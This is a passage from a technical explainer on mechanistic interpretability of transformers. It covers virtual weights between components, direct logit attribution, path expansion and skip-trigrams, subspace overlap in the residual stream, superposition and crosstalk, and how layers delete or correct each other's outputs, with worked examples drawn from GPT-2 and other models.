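$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1\\ 1 & 0 & -2 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 2\\ 0\\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1\\ 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

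Reader B reads both coordinates that the writer uses, but the two contributions cancel. If the writer is three times as active, it writes $(6, 0, 3)$, and the readers receive 3 and 0. If a layer in between adds $(0, 4, 1)$ to the original vector, reader A's input rises from 1 to 4, of which the writer still contributes 1.

### Pairs of writers and readers

One can pair any writer with any later reader. The table lists five cases, with the size of each matrix in GPT-2 small.

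| From | To | Virtual weights | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Unembedding | $W_UW_E$ | 50,257 × 50,257 |
| MLP layer | Later MLP layer | $W_IW_O$ | 3,072 × 3,072 |
| MLP layer | Unembedding | $W_UW_O$ | 50,257 × 3,072 |
| MLP layer | Values of a later head | $W_VW_O$ | 64 × 3,072 |
| Embedding | MLP layer, through a head | $W_IW_{OV}W_E$ | 3,072 × 50,257 |

A transformer with no layers only embeds the current token and unembeds it again. Its logits are $W_UW_Et$, where $t$ is a vector with a one for the current token and zeros for all others. Its predictions can depend only on the current token, so training can at best make $W_UW_E$ approximate the logarithms of the bigram probabilities (how likely each token is to follow another). Every larger model also contains this term, and Elhage and colleagues find that it often represents word pairs that general rules of grammar don't cover,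 such as "Obama" after "Barack".

If $W_U$ reversed $W_E$, as the name "unembedding" suggests, their product would predict that every token repeats itself. GPT-2 has a related problem because it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Ignoring normalisation, its product is $W_E^\top W_E$, which is symmetric, so the direct path gives "Barack" after "Obama" the same score as "Obama" after "Barack". Any difference between the two has to come from the model's layers.

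The virtual weight between two neurons is the dot product of the earlier neuron's write direction and the later neuron's read direction. Many newer models use gated neurons, which have two read directions. A gated neuron computes one number from each, passes one of them through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. An earlier neuron therefore has two virtual weights to each gated neuron, and because the two inputs multiply, the sign of either weight alone doesn't determine whether the connection excites or inhibits. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, treat a gated neuron's two read directions and its write direction as one unit.

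An attention head has three read matrices, so an earlier component with output matrix $W_O$ can affect the head's queries, keys or values through $W_QW_O$, $W_KW_O$ or $W_VW_O$ respectively. When the earlier component is also an attention head, researchers call this composition.

A head can also stand in the middle of a connection. In a model with one layer, the input of a neuron with read direction $r$ at position $i$ is

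$$r\cdot x_i = r^\top W_E\,t_i + \sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\; r^\top W^h_{OV}W_E\,t_j ,$$

if position enters only inside the attention calculation. The first term contains the neuron's weight for the current token. The others contain its weights for tokens that a head attends to, and here the attention pattern multiplies the virtual weight. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 for "keys" through a certain head. If the head at "cabinet" gives "keys" an attention weight of 0.5, the neuron receives 1 from it, and if the head attends elsewhere, the neuron receives nothing.

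Elhage and colleagues compare this to image convolutional networks, where a neuron has a separate set of weights for each relative position, such as one pixel to the left, while a transformer's neuron has a separate set for each attention head. In each text, the attention pattern determines which positions these weights apply to. A head that always attends to the previous token exactly reproduces an ordinary convolution.

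### Direct logit attribution

For a neuron with write direction $w$, the vector $W_Uw$ gives the amount that one unit of activation adds directly to each token's logit. A neuron in the last MLP layer affects the output only in this way, apart from its influence on the final normalisation. An earlier neuron can also affect the output through later layers, and $W_Uw$ does not include those indirect effects.

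The same calculation works for a whole head or MLP layer. Researchers run the model on a text, record what component $c$ writes at the last position, and compute

$$\frac{u_t\cdot \Delta_c}{\sigma},$$

where $u_t$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $t$ and $\sigma$ is the recorded scale of the final normalisation. This is direct logit attribution. Without a correction, a component that raises every logit equally would get credit for nothing. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, therefore subtract the average of all rows from $u_t$. For a choice between two answers, they use the difference between the two rows.

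The contributions add up to the model's actual output, so they are easy to check. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied models of 3 to 4 billion parameters that label sentences after seeing a few labelled examples in the prompt. The contributions of all heads and MLP layers summed to within 0.05 nats of the answer's logit. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and one nat multiplies the odds of an answer by about 2.7.) In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the contributions summed to 0.04 more than the true difference between two logits, which was 4.31.

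Such a sum can show which components to examine next. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies it to 50 models that predict the rank of elliptic curves, a quantity from number theory. On average, the second MLP layer contributed 3.2 times as much as the first and 7.5 times as much as a single head, so the paper then examines that layer's neurons. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines single heads in a model that fills in Sudoku grids. Some of these heads lower the logits of digits already present in a particular row, column or box. Attribution alone doesn't establish that the model depends on a head, so the study also replaced the outputs of such heads with their averages and measured how the logits of illegal moves changed.

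One can divide a head's contribution further by source position. What head $h$ moves from position $j$ to the last position $i$ contributes $A_{ij}\,u_t\cdot W_{OV}x_j/\sigma$. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums these terms over two stretches of the prompt to find how much each stretch contributes to the next token.

A small total can hide large contributions that cancel out. In the *Sparse Readout Prism* example, the final layer contributed only 0.7 on net. Splitting that contribution into features (learned directions that each stand for a recognisable property of the text) showed that features for verifying and checking contributed 3.5, but features for "assume" and similar verbs offset most of it. Direct logit attribution can also mislead when a later component removes what an earlier one wrote.

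### From a product of layers to a sum of paths

A transformer applies its layers one after another, which suggests a product. Elhage and colleagues turn this product into a sum, a step they call path expansion. Take a model with one attention layer and no MLP layer. Let $E$ stand for embedding all tokens, $H_1, \dots, H_n$ for the heads, $U$ for unembedding, and 1 for the residual stream, which passes its contents on unchanged. The logits are

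$$U\,(1 + H_1 + \dots + H_n)\,E\,t \;=\; UE\,t + UH_1E\,t + \dots + UH_nE\,t .$$

Each term on the right is a complete path from the input tokens to the logits. One path runs along the stream alone, and each of the others passes through a single head. At position $i$ this reads

$$\text{logits}_i = W_UW_E\,t_i + \sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\;W_UW^h_{OV}W_E\,t_j .$$

Multiplying out the brackets is valid only if the heads are linear, so the method freezes the attention patterns. With the weights $A^h_{ij}$ held constant, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. The frozen formula gives exactly the model's logits for the original text, but it may not give the right logits if a token is replaced, because the model would then compute new attention patterns.

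In a one-layer model, even the attention patterns come from a matrix indexed only by tokens. Ignoring position, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ before scaling and softmax is $t_i^\top\,(W_E^\top W_{QK}W_E)\,t_j$. Two matrices therefore describe a head completely, each with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary.

### Skip-trigrams

These two matrices involve three tokens: an earlier token that the head attends to, the current token, and a possible next token. In "keep … in mind", these are "keep", "in" and "mind". The expanded QK matrix determines how strongly the head at "in" attends to "keep", and the expanded OV matrix determines how much attending to "keep" raises the logit of "mind". Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram because any number of tokens can come between the first two. On their account, a one-layer attention-only model is a bigram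 table plus a set of skip-trigram tables, one for each head.

The largest entries show that most heads use much of their capacity for copying. A head raises the probability of the token it attends to, and the QK matrix restricts this to places where that token could plausibly come next. Some heads handle quirks of the tokenizer. For example, "Ralph" is one token after a space but is otherwise split into "R" and "alph". At "R", such a head attends to an earlier "Ralph" and predicts "alph".

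They also counted the copying heads, using the eigenvalues of $W_UW_{OV}W_E$. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly copy. The measure isn't conclusive, since a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower the logit of a token it receives. But it is quick to compute, because this 50,000-by-50,000 matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the 64-by-64 matrix $W_VW_EW_UW_O$.

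The tables also explain some odd mistakes. For a given earlier token, a head's effect is the product of two numbers, one that depends on the current token and one that depends on the next token. So if a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their models. A model can avoid them only by using other heads or the direct path.

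The tables are still hard to interpret. One expanded OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. QK scores can't be compared across current tokens, because softmax normalises each token's scores separately. An entry near zero may mean that the connection is useless, or that another head already provides it. Elhage and colleagues liken the result to a giant linear regression, in which every number has a clear meaning but there are too many to keep in mind.

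### How quickly paths multiply

Each additional attention layer adds another bracket to the product in the path expansion. Two layers of 12 heads give $(1+12)^2 = 169$ paths: one direct path, 24 through a single head and 144 through two heads. The 12 layers of GPT-2 small would give $13^{12}$ paths through its heads, or about 23 trillion. Only 144 of these pass through exactly one head, 9,504 through two and 380,160 through three, so it is practical to list every path only when the paths are short.

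Elhage and colleagues measured how much longer paths matter without listing them. They first record all attention patterns. In a second run with frozen patterns, they save each head's output but add nothing to the stream, so that only the direct path affects the prediction. In a third run, they add the outputs saved in the second, which brings in all paths through one head. Each further run allows one more head per path, and the drop in loss from one run to the next measures what paths of that length contribute. In their two-layer model, paths through two heads made little difference. The second layer may still depend on the first, because freezing the patterns hides any influence of the first layer on where the second attends. The result is also weak evidence about deeper models, which have far more long paths.

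Paths through MLP layers are even harder to analyze, because no fixed product of matrices describes a path through a neuron. Chen and colleagues handle this by fixing the attention weights and the neurons' activations at their values from one run. They then work backwards from a logit, dividing each component's credit among the earlier components that contributed to its input. When listing paths, they drop every contribution below 0.001, so they may miss weak paths in deep models. They can still compute each input token's total credit exactly, because that doesn't require listing the paths.

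### Direct effect and total effect

A virtual weight gives a writer's effect on a reader when the outputs of the layers in between are held fixed. The total effect also includes how those layers respond to the writer, so it can be quite different. In the three-dimensional example, suppose there is a third neuron between the writer and the readers. It uses ReLU, has read direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and write direction $(0, 1, 1)$, and receives no other input. When the writer adds $(2, 0, 1)$, this neuron receives 2 and adds $(0, 2, 2)$, so the stream becomes $(2, 2, 3)$. Reader A still receives 1, but Reader B, whose virtual weight from the writer is zero, now receives $2 - 6 = -4$.

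Gao and Gao separated direct from indirect effects in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers. They prepared pairs of prompts that differ in the class of one example sentence. They took the outputs of 20 heads that retrieve the label from the run on one prompt and inserted them into the run on the other. This reduced the model's preference for the correct label by 1.08 nats. The reduction was 0.81 nats when they also held the inputs of all attention heads in the last six layers at their original values, and 0.39 nats when they held the inputs of the MLP layers there as well.

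About a third of the effect on the logits thus did not depend on the last six layers. Gao and Gao attribute this third to the direct path, although some of it may have passed through components in earlier layers, which they did not hold fixed. The proportion was similar in SmolLM3-3B. In Llama-3.2-3B, holding the late layers fixed did not reduce the effect, so its heads apparently act on the logits directly. The share of a component's effect that a virtual weight captures therefore varies between models that do the same task.

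Chen and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether direct connections matter. They measured the strength of a connection from a component to a later MLP layer by the length of $W_I\Delta_c$, which is what the layer receives from the component on a given text. They subtracted the component's output from the inputs of all later MLP layers and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Across five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation within a layer between connection strength and the drop in prediction quality ranged from 0.86 to 0.96. For connections to attention layers, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.86.

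A strong contribution can still be irrelevant to a particular task. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on short texts that name Alice and Bob, then name Bob again and stop just as he hands someone a drink. The right continuation is "Alice". Earlier experiments had identified the components that this task depends on. The identified components in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often on control prompts in which no name occurs twice. Components in the first layer contributed heavily to both kinds of prompt, so their contributions had little to do with the task. The two groups would have been hard to tell apart without suitable control prompts.

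### Gradients, messages and correlations

The gradient of a reader's input with respect to a writer's activations is also a matrix of the same size as $W_IW_O$. If $J$ is the derivative of everything the layers in between add, and the scale of normalisation is held constant, this gradient is

$$W_I\,(1 + J)\,W_O = W_IW_O + W_IJW_O .$$

The virtual weight is the part that is the same for every text, while $J$ changes with the text. In the example with the third neuron, the gradient for reader B is −4 as long as that neuron is active, but becomes zero if another component pushes the neuron's input well below zero. The virtual weight is zero in both cases.

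A virtual weight also doesn't measure how active the writer is. Tan and colleagues call the product $W_IW_Oa$, which a reader receives on a given text, the "message". A neuron that never activates sends no message, however large its virtual weights are. Tan and colleagues also compute $(W_IW_O)^\top g$, where $g$ is the gradient of a performance measure at the reader's input. This vector shows how sensitive the performance measure is to the writer's activations through this connection alone. That sensitivity can be high even when the message is zero, and it can be low despite a large message, for instance if the reader's softmax is already saturated.

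Correlation is a separate property, because two neurons that respond to the same words are correlated even if they aren't connected. Wang compared the two properties in GPT-2 small. Among pairs of neurons whose write and read directions have a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value, the median absolute correlation on natural text was 0.31, compared with 0.03 among random pairs. Strongly connected neurons tend to be active together, but this comparison doesn't establish that one causes the other's activity, so Wang describes the connections found in the weights as potential ones.

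### Many weights from few parameters

In a transformer with $L$ layers, all $L(L-1)/2$ pairs of layers have direct connections because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. A plain network of the same depth directly connects only the $L - 1$ pairs of neighbouring layers. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of MLP layers with about 9.4 million virtual weights each, roughly 620 million in total. Wang counts 130 billion for Pythia-6.9B. If MLP layers have four neurons per dimension of the stream, there are exactly $L - 1$ virtual weights between neurons for every parameter in the MLP matrices, which is 11 in GPT-2 small and 31 in Pythia-6.9B.

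Training therefore can't set virtual weights one by one. Changing a neuron's write direction changes its virtual weights to all later readers at once, and changing its read direction changes those from all earlier writers. The width of the stream also limits the rank of the virtual weight matrix. Between two MLP layers of GPT-2 small, this matrix is 3,072 by 3,072, but its rank is at most 768 because the stream has 768 dimensions.

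The limit is easiest to see in a stream with a single dimension, where reading and writing each mean multiplying by a number. Suppose two writers have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and two readers have weights $r_1$ and $r_2$. For the first writer to reach the first reader and the second writer to reach the second reader, $r_1w_1$ and $r_2w_2$ must both be nonzero. All four weights are then nonzero, so $r_1w_2$ and $r_2w_1$ are nonzero too, and each writer also reaches the wrong reader. The skip-trigram errors arise in the same way.

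In a model the size of GPT-2 small, connecting each neuron of one layer to exactly one neuron of another would require an identity matrix of rank 3,072. The nearest matrix of rank 768, the dimension of the stream, leaves out three quarters of it, measured by the squared Frobenius norm. When more connections share the stream than it has dimensions, some unwanted entries are unavoidable. Researchers call the entries that serve no purpose interference weights. The limit is tighter for a single head, because any product that includes its matrices has rank at most 64.

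## How subspaces decide which components can interact

A head in GPT-2 small writes only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, so a later component that reads nothing from that subspace receives nothing directly from the head. We can also use subspaces to work out how much room the stream has for separate messages and what happens when that room runs out.

### When a block of virtual weights is zero

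A component's write subspace consists of all linear combinations of the columns of its write matrix $W_O$, and it contains every vector the component can add to the stream, ignoring biases. Its read subspace consists of all linear combinations of the rows of its read matrix $W_I$. For an ordinary neuron, each subspace is a line. An attention head has one write subspace and three read subspaces, for its queries, keys and values.

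A reader responds only to the part of the stream inside its read subspace. Any stream vector $x$ is the sum of a part $p$ in that subspace and a part $n$ perpendicular to it. Every row of $W_I$ lies in the subspace, so its dot product with $n$ is zero and $W_Ix = W_I(p+n) = W_Ip$.

A writer has no direct effect on a reader exactly when its write subspace is orthogonal to the reader's read subspace, meaning that every vector in one is at right angles to every vector in the other. Each virtual weight between them is the dot product of a row of $W_I$ and a column of $W_O$, so if the subspaces are orthogonal, all the virtual weights are zero and $W_IW_Oa = 0$ for any activations $a$. Conversely, if $W_IW_O = 0$, every row of $W_I$ is orthogonal to every column of $W_O$, and so are all their linear combinations, which make up the two subspaces. The writer can still affect the reader through a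 third component or by changing the scale of the normalisation.

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that heads "can very easily write to completely disjoint subspaces and not interact". If "disjoint" means only that two subspaces share no direction, heads using disjoint subspaces can still interact. For example, two lines in a plane that cross at 45 degrees share only the origin, but a component that reads along one line receives 71% of the length of a vector written along the other.

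### How easily heads can avoid each other

In GPT-2 small, a head can avoid a given 64-dimensional read subspace by writing anywhere in the other 704 dimensions of the residual stream, but there isn't enough room for all the heads in the model to avoid each other this way. The stream holds at most 12 mutually orthogonal subspaces of 64 dimensions, enough for the heads of one layer, and the model has 144 heads. If the read matrices all read independent directions, a head can be orthogonal to at most 11 of them, but four later heads have 12 between them. Pythia-6.9B has the same problem, since its 4,096 dimensions hold only 32 orthogonal subspaces of 128 dimensions, again enough for one layer.

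Heads whose subspaces are chosen at random still overlap. Suppose one head writes a vector of length one in a random direction in a 768-dimensional residual stream, and another head reads from a 64-dimensional subspace. In coordinates whose first 64 axes span that subspace, the squares of the vector's 768 coordinates add up to one and are equal on average, so the first 64 add up to $64/768$ on average, or about 8.3%. That is the share of the squared length, so the second head receives about 29% of the length.

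Principal angles describe the overlap of two subspaces in more detail. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle one can find at right angles to the first pair of vectors, and so on. Two different planes through the origin of ordinary space always share a line, so their first principal angle is zero and their second is the angle between the planes. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $U^\top U'$. (The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a certain set of perpendicular directions.)

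Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, add up the squared cosines:

$$\sum_i\cos^2\theta_i = \|U^\top U'\|_F^2 .$$

For two heads of GPT-2 small, this sum is 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal and 64 if they are identical. Between random subspaces its mean is $64^2/768 = 5.33$, again one twelfth of the maximum, and their formula for the variance gives a standard deviation of only 0.11. A random pair with almost no overlap would lie nearly 50 standard deviations below the mean. The overlap is also uneven across directions. The first principal angle of a random pair is about 56 degrees, so the reader receives about 55% of the length of a vector written along the writer's best-aligned direction.

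Very weak coupling between two heads therefore has to be learned, and Wang found that it is absent at initialisation and develops later in training than strong coupling. In trained GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the overlaps between write subspaces and the read subspaces of other heads clearly depart from the random distribution. They advise caution in testing single pairs against this distribution, because even the types of overlap closest to random have a different spread from the formula's prediction.

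Heads in the same layer can't affect one another, but if their write subspaces overlap, later components read their outputs mixed together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) measures this overlap in one layer of a small language model, where most heads help to attend to the previous token. When each direction is weighted by how much the data varies along it, the heads' read subspaces overlap about as much as random ones or slightly less, and their write subspaces about as much or slightly more. These heads clearly don't write to orthogonal subspaces.

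### Bandwidth and the dimensions in use

A component's output stays in the sum, so Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth. They expected demand for these dimensions to be very high because each half of a 50-layer model has 100 neurons per dimension. Attention heads add to the demand, since the heads in one layer together usually output as many numbers as the stream has dimensions. The first half of GPT-2 small has 18,432 neurons, and its heads output 4,608 numbers, which makes a total of 30 for each of the stream's 768 dimensions.

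The stream can't preserve the activations of all 18,432 neurons if they vary independently. The neurons' write matrices together form a map into 768 dimensions, which sends a subspace of at least 17,664 dimensions to zero. Two patterns of activity that differ by a vector in that subspace produce the same stream, so no later component can respond to them differently.

The stream also has to carry the input tokens and the prediction. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of the stream these occupy with principal-component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In wide models, the embeddings and unembeddings each lay mostly in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. A joint analysis showed that the two matrices shared some directions but not others. Elhage and colleagues concluded that most dimensions are "free" for other layers.

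Later measurements of GPT-2 are less clear. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) finds that between 10 and 30 directions of its token embeddings stand out, but the remaining singular values flatten out rather than dropping to zero. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for the unembedding, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) finds that its singular values come close to zero only from about the 755th of 768, so by that measure only about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the output.

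Directions that the unembedding barely reads are not necessarily free, because some components write to them. The same paper describes "entropy neurons", which write almost exclusively to such directions and, like the confidence neurons of GPT-2 Medium, act through the final normalisation. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) finds MLP components in LLaMA 2 that write mostly to these directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that the directions hold a substantial part of the stream's length but have little direct effect on the next token. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) disputes that they are unimportant.

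The stream does seem to have spare room, however. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a new model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and found that it uses about a quarter of the stream's width, the same quarter at every depth. Oskin then added two artificial components, one to write a signal along a randomly chosen direction and one to read it. No other component was specifically oriented to read that direction, but by the calculation above, some of the signal would still fall within every head's read subspaces.

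### Superposition and crosstalk

A model can store more features in the residual stream than the stream has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal. This is called superposition, and it causes crosstalk, in which information meant for one component also reaches others.

For a small example, take a stream with two dimensions and three writers, whose write directions have length one and lie 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Three ReLU neurons read the same three directions. The virtual weights are

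$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12\\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

If only the first writer is active, with a strength of 1, the readers receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the message arrives without crosstalk. If the first two writers are active, the readers receive 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both messages arrive at half strength. If all three are active, their vectors cancel and no reader receives anything.

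Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training produces such arrangements. They trained a small network to compress five features of varying importance into two numbers and then recover them with $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx + b)$. When all features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so each active feature produces some positive crosstalk, which a negative bias $b$ can remove.

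A version of the network without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. Storing more, which is called superposition, helps only if features are rarely active together and the component reading them can filter out small inputs. A neuron can filter them out, but a head's value matrix and the unembedding are linear, so they pass on the interference between features.

In a wide stream, the crosstalk between any two messages is small. Random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. Training can change which pairs interfere, but it can hardly lower this average, because the root-mean-square cosine of 18,432 unit vectors in 768 dimensions is at least 0.035 however they are arranged.

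Small amounts of crosstalk add up, though. Suppose $k$ messages of strength 1 are active in random directions. A reader tuned to some other direction then receives noise with a typical size of

$$\sqrt{k/d}\,.$$

For $d = 768$, this is 0.11 with 10 active messages, 0.36 with 100, and 1 with 768, which equals the strength of a real message.

Width still matters in superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) tests this in toy models with 10,240 features. Under strong superposition, the loss is roughly inversely proportional to the width. The average squared cosine between random directions falls at the same rate.

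### How many messages are active at once

The noise depends on how many messages are active at once, so counting all neurons overstates the demand for bandwidth if most of them are inactive at any moment. But sparse activity alone may not keep the noise low. With 100 neurons per dimension, an activity rate of 1% still leaves one active neuron per dimension, and if these wrote in random directions with equal strength, the noise would be as large as a message. For the noise to be a tenth as large, only one neuron in 10,000 could be active.

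Real neurons don't write in random directions, and several active neurons may contribute to a single signal. Oskin's measurements suggest that few components matter for any one prediction, counting each neuron and each channel of an attention head as a component. In the model trained for the study, 53 components account for 90% of a prediction's net logit. Eight are enough to produce the predicted token when Oskin sets all other components at that position to zero, whereas eight randomly chosen components never produced it in 115 predictions. In 12 models that others had trained, with up to 7 billion parameters, between 2 and 16 components were enough. Three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the stream it received, so much of what layers write carries no new information.

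But this test clears only one position. The streams at earlier positions keep all their contents, and attention can still read from them. Oskin also found that about a dozen earlier components account for 90% of a neuron's net input, while it takes many thousands to account for 90% of the sum of the contributions' absolute values. A typical neuron therefore receives many small contributions that mostly cancel, as one would expect in a crowded stream.

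### How a component can delete a message

Another way to save bandwidth is to cancel a message, by adding its negative, once the components that need it have read it.

A ReLU neuron with a read direction $r$ of length one and the write direction $-r$ can remove the stream's component along $r$. If $r\cdot x = 2$, the neuron adds $-2r$, which leaves nothing in that direction. If $r\cdot x$ is negative, the neuron adds nothing. A head can also delete a component if it attends to its own position. If the stream contains an eigenvector $v$ of $W_{OV}$ with eigenvalue −1, the head adds $-v$, which cancels $v$. An eigenvalue of −0.5 would remove half of $v$, and one of −2 would reverse it. With normalisation, how much is deleted also depends on the scale of the stream.

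Elhage and colleagues saw hints of both mechanisms. Some neurons had a very negative cosine similarity between their read and write directions, and some heads with large negative eigenvalues attended mainly to the current token. They suggested that these components might perform "memory management", clearing dimensions for later use, and that they might also delete information only under certain conditions, for other reasons.

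In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined the neurons of 12 models with gated activation functions. They call a neuron an enrichment neuron if it strengthens a direction that it reads, and a depletion neuron if it weakens that direction. In all 12 models, the median cosine between a neuron's linear read direction and its write direction is positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last few. In GPT-2, which has no gates, the order is different, and most depletion neurons are in earlier layers.

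Few of these neurons only erase. Their cosines are rarely close to −1, and in GPT-2 they stay roughly within ±0.8. A neuron with a cosine of −0.8 that removes one unit of a message also adds 0.75 units in a new direction. The effect can even reverse. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B that normally weakens the direction for "again". After words such as "once", where "again" is plausible, its gate is slightly negative, so it strengthens that direction instead.

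### Clean-up in a four-layer model

Weights can show only that a component could delete something. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, caught a model doing it. They studied GELU-4L, a GPT-2-style model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a stream of 512 dimensions. Its training data consisted of 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. To measure how much of a component's output $b$ is present in another vector $a$, they used the projection ratio

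$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}.$$

If $a$ is the stream, a ratio of 1 means it contains all of $b$, and a ratio of 0 means it contains nothing in the direction of $b$. If $a$ is another component's output, a negative ratio means that component removes some of $b$.

They ran the model on 300 samples of its training data and tracked the output of one head in the first layer, L0H2 (layers and heads count from zero). The ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed there through the second layer. It fell to 0.12 in the third layer's attention, where six of the eight heads removed parts of L0H2's output. The combined output of these six heads had a median ratio of −0.907, meaning that they removed about 91% of what L0H2 had written.

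These heads might have written in the opposite direction by coincidence, so Janiak and colleagues tested whether they were responding to L0H2. They subtracted L0H2's output from the input to the heads' value matrices and left everything else unchanged. The ratio after the third attention layer was now 0.91, and the six heads' individual ratios fell close to zero. Most of the deletion therefore depended on a direct connection from L0H2 to the values of the later heads. The ratio dropped again later in the model, so later components apparently remove part of the output too.

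The experiment shows that one head's output is deleted in one small model. Showing that the purpose is to free bandwidth would also need evidence that later components use the cleared directions for something else.

### Clearing space or correcting mistakes

Deletion turned out to be common in larger models, but in a form that fits the bandwidth explanation poorly. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared the outputs of all pairs of layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's output tended to partly oppose that of the layer just before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. If two outputs have equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. The cancelling part makes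 up only 4% of the later output's squared length, so most of what the later layer writes is something else.

The effect comes from training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of the training steps and present by 21%. It is also a response to the previous layer's output. When Patrawala and colleagues added an extra multiple of that output to the stream, the next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the output, the next layer in many cases wrote in the direction of the missing output, as if replacing it.

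Patrawala and colleagues calculated how the next layer responds to a small change in each direction of its input. The directions in which the previous layer had written most strongly fell into two groups. The next layer almost completely cancelled changes in one group and amplified changes in the other by about half.

They point out that a model that deletes messages to save space could do so at any later layer, after several layers had read them, whereas immediate reversal leaves only one layer to use the message. They suggest instead that a layer proposes several features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. They did not test this idea directly.

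The results neither replicate nor contradict the 2023 study of GELU-4L. GPT-2 and Phi are the two families without immediate reversal, and GELU-4L's architecture is similar to GPT-2's. GELU-4L's heads deleted L0H2's output only after a whole layer in between had been able to read it, which is closer to what Elhage and colleagues had in mind.

Other studies compare a layer's output with the whole stream. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) interprets a negative cosine between the two as erasure and a positive one as amplification, and measures how many layers a model uses effectively by the depth at which the average cosine changes from negative to positive. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) finds that in most of the pretrained models it examines, middle layers write nearly at right angles to the stream and later layers write increasingly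 along it. This seems to conflict with the depletion neurons that Gerstner and Schütze found in the last layers, but they counted all neurons equally, active or not, while a layer's output depends mostly on strongly active neurons.

Old messages can also stay in the stream. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studies two-layer models that sort lists. Once the first MLP layer has read the first attention layer's output, removing that output from the stream takes away nothing the model needs for its decisions. Normally the output stays there, unused and apparently harmless. An old message must be deleted if a later component would otherwise read it by mistake. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives an example in its theory of transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly. The layer reads the same directions each time, so the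 construction has to reset intermediate values to zero before the next round.

### Why deletion misleads direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution treats a component's output as if it reached the end of the model unchanged. Suppose a head writes $v$ and later heads respond by writing $-0.9v$. For a token with unembedding row $u$, the method credits the head with $u\cdot v/\sigma$ and the later heads with $-0.9\,u\cdot v/\sigma$. If the first number is 2, the second is −1.8, and their sum is 0.2. The sum is correct, but 2 overstates the head's effect on the prediction, because removing the head would also remove the −1.8.

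Janiak and colleagues measured this in GELU-4L. At every position in 30 text samples, they calculated how much L0H2 contributed to the logit difference between the two most likely tokens. They did the same for the part of the six later heads' output that depended on L0H2. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.702, and on average the later heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent effect.

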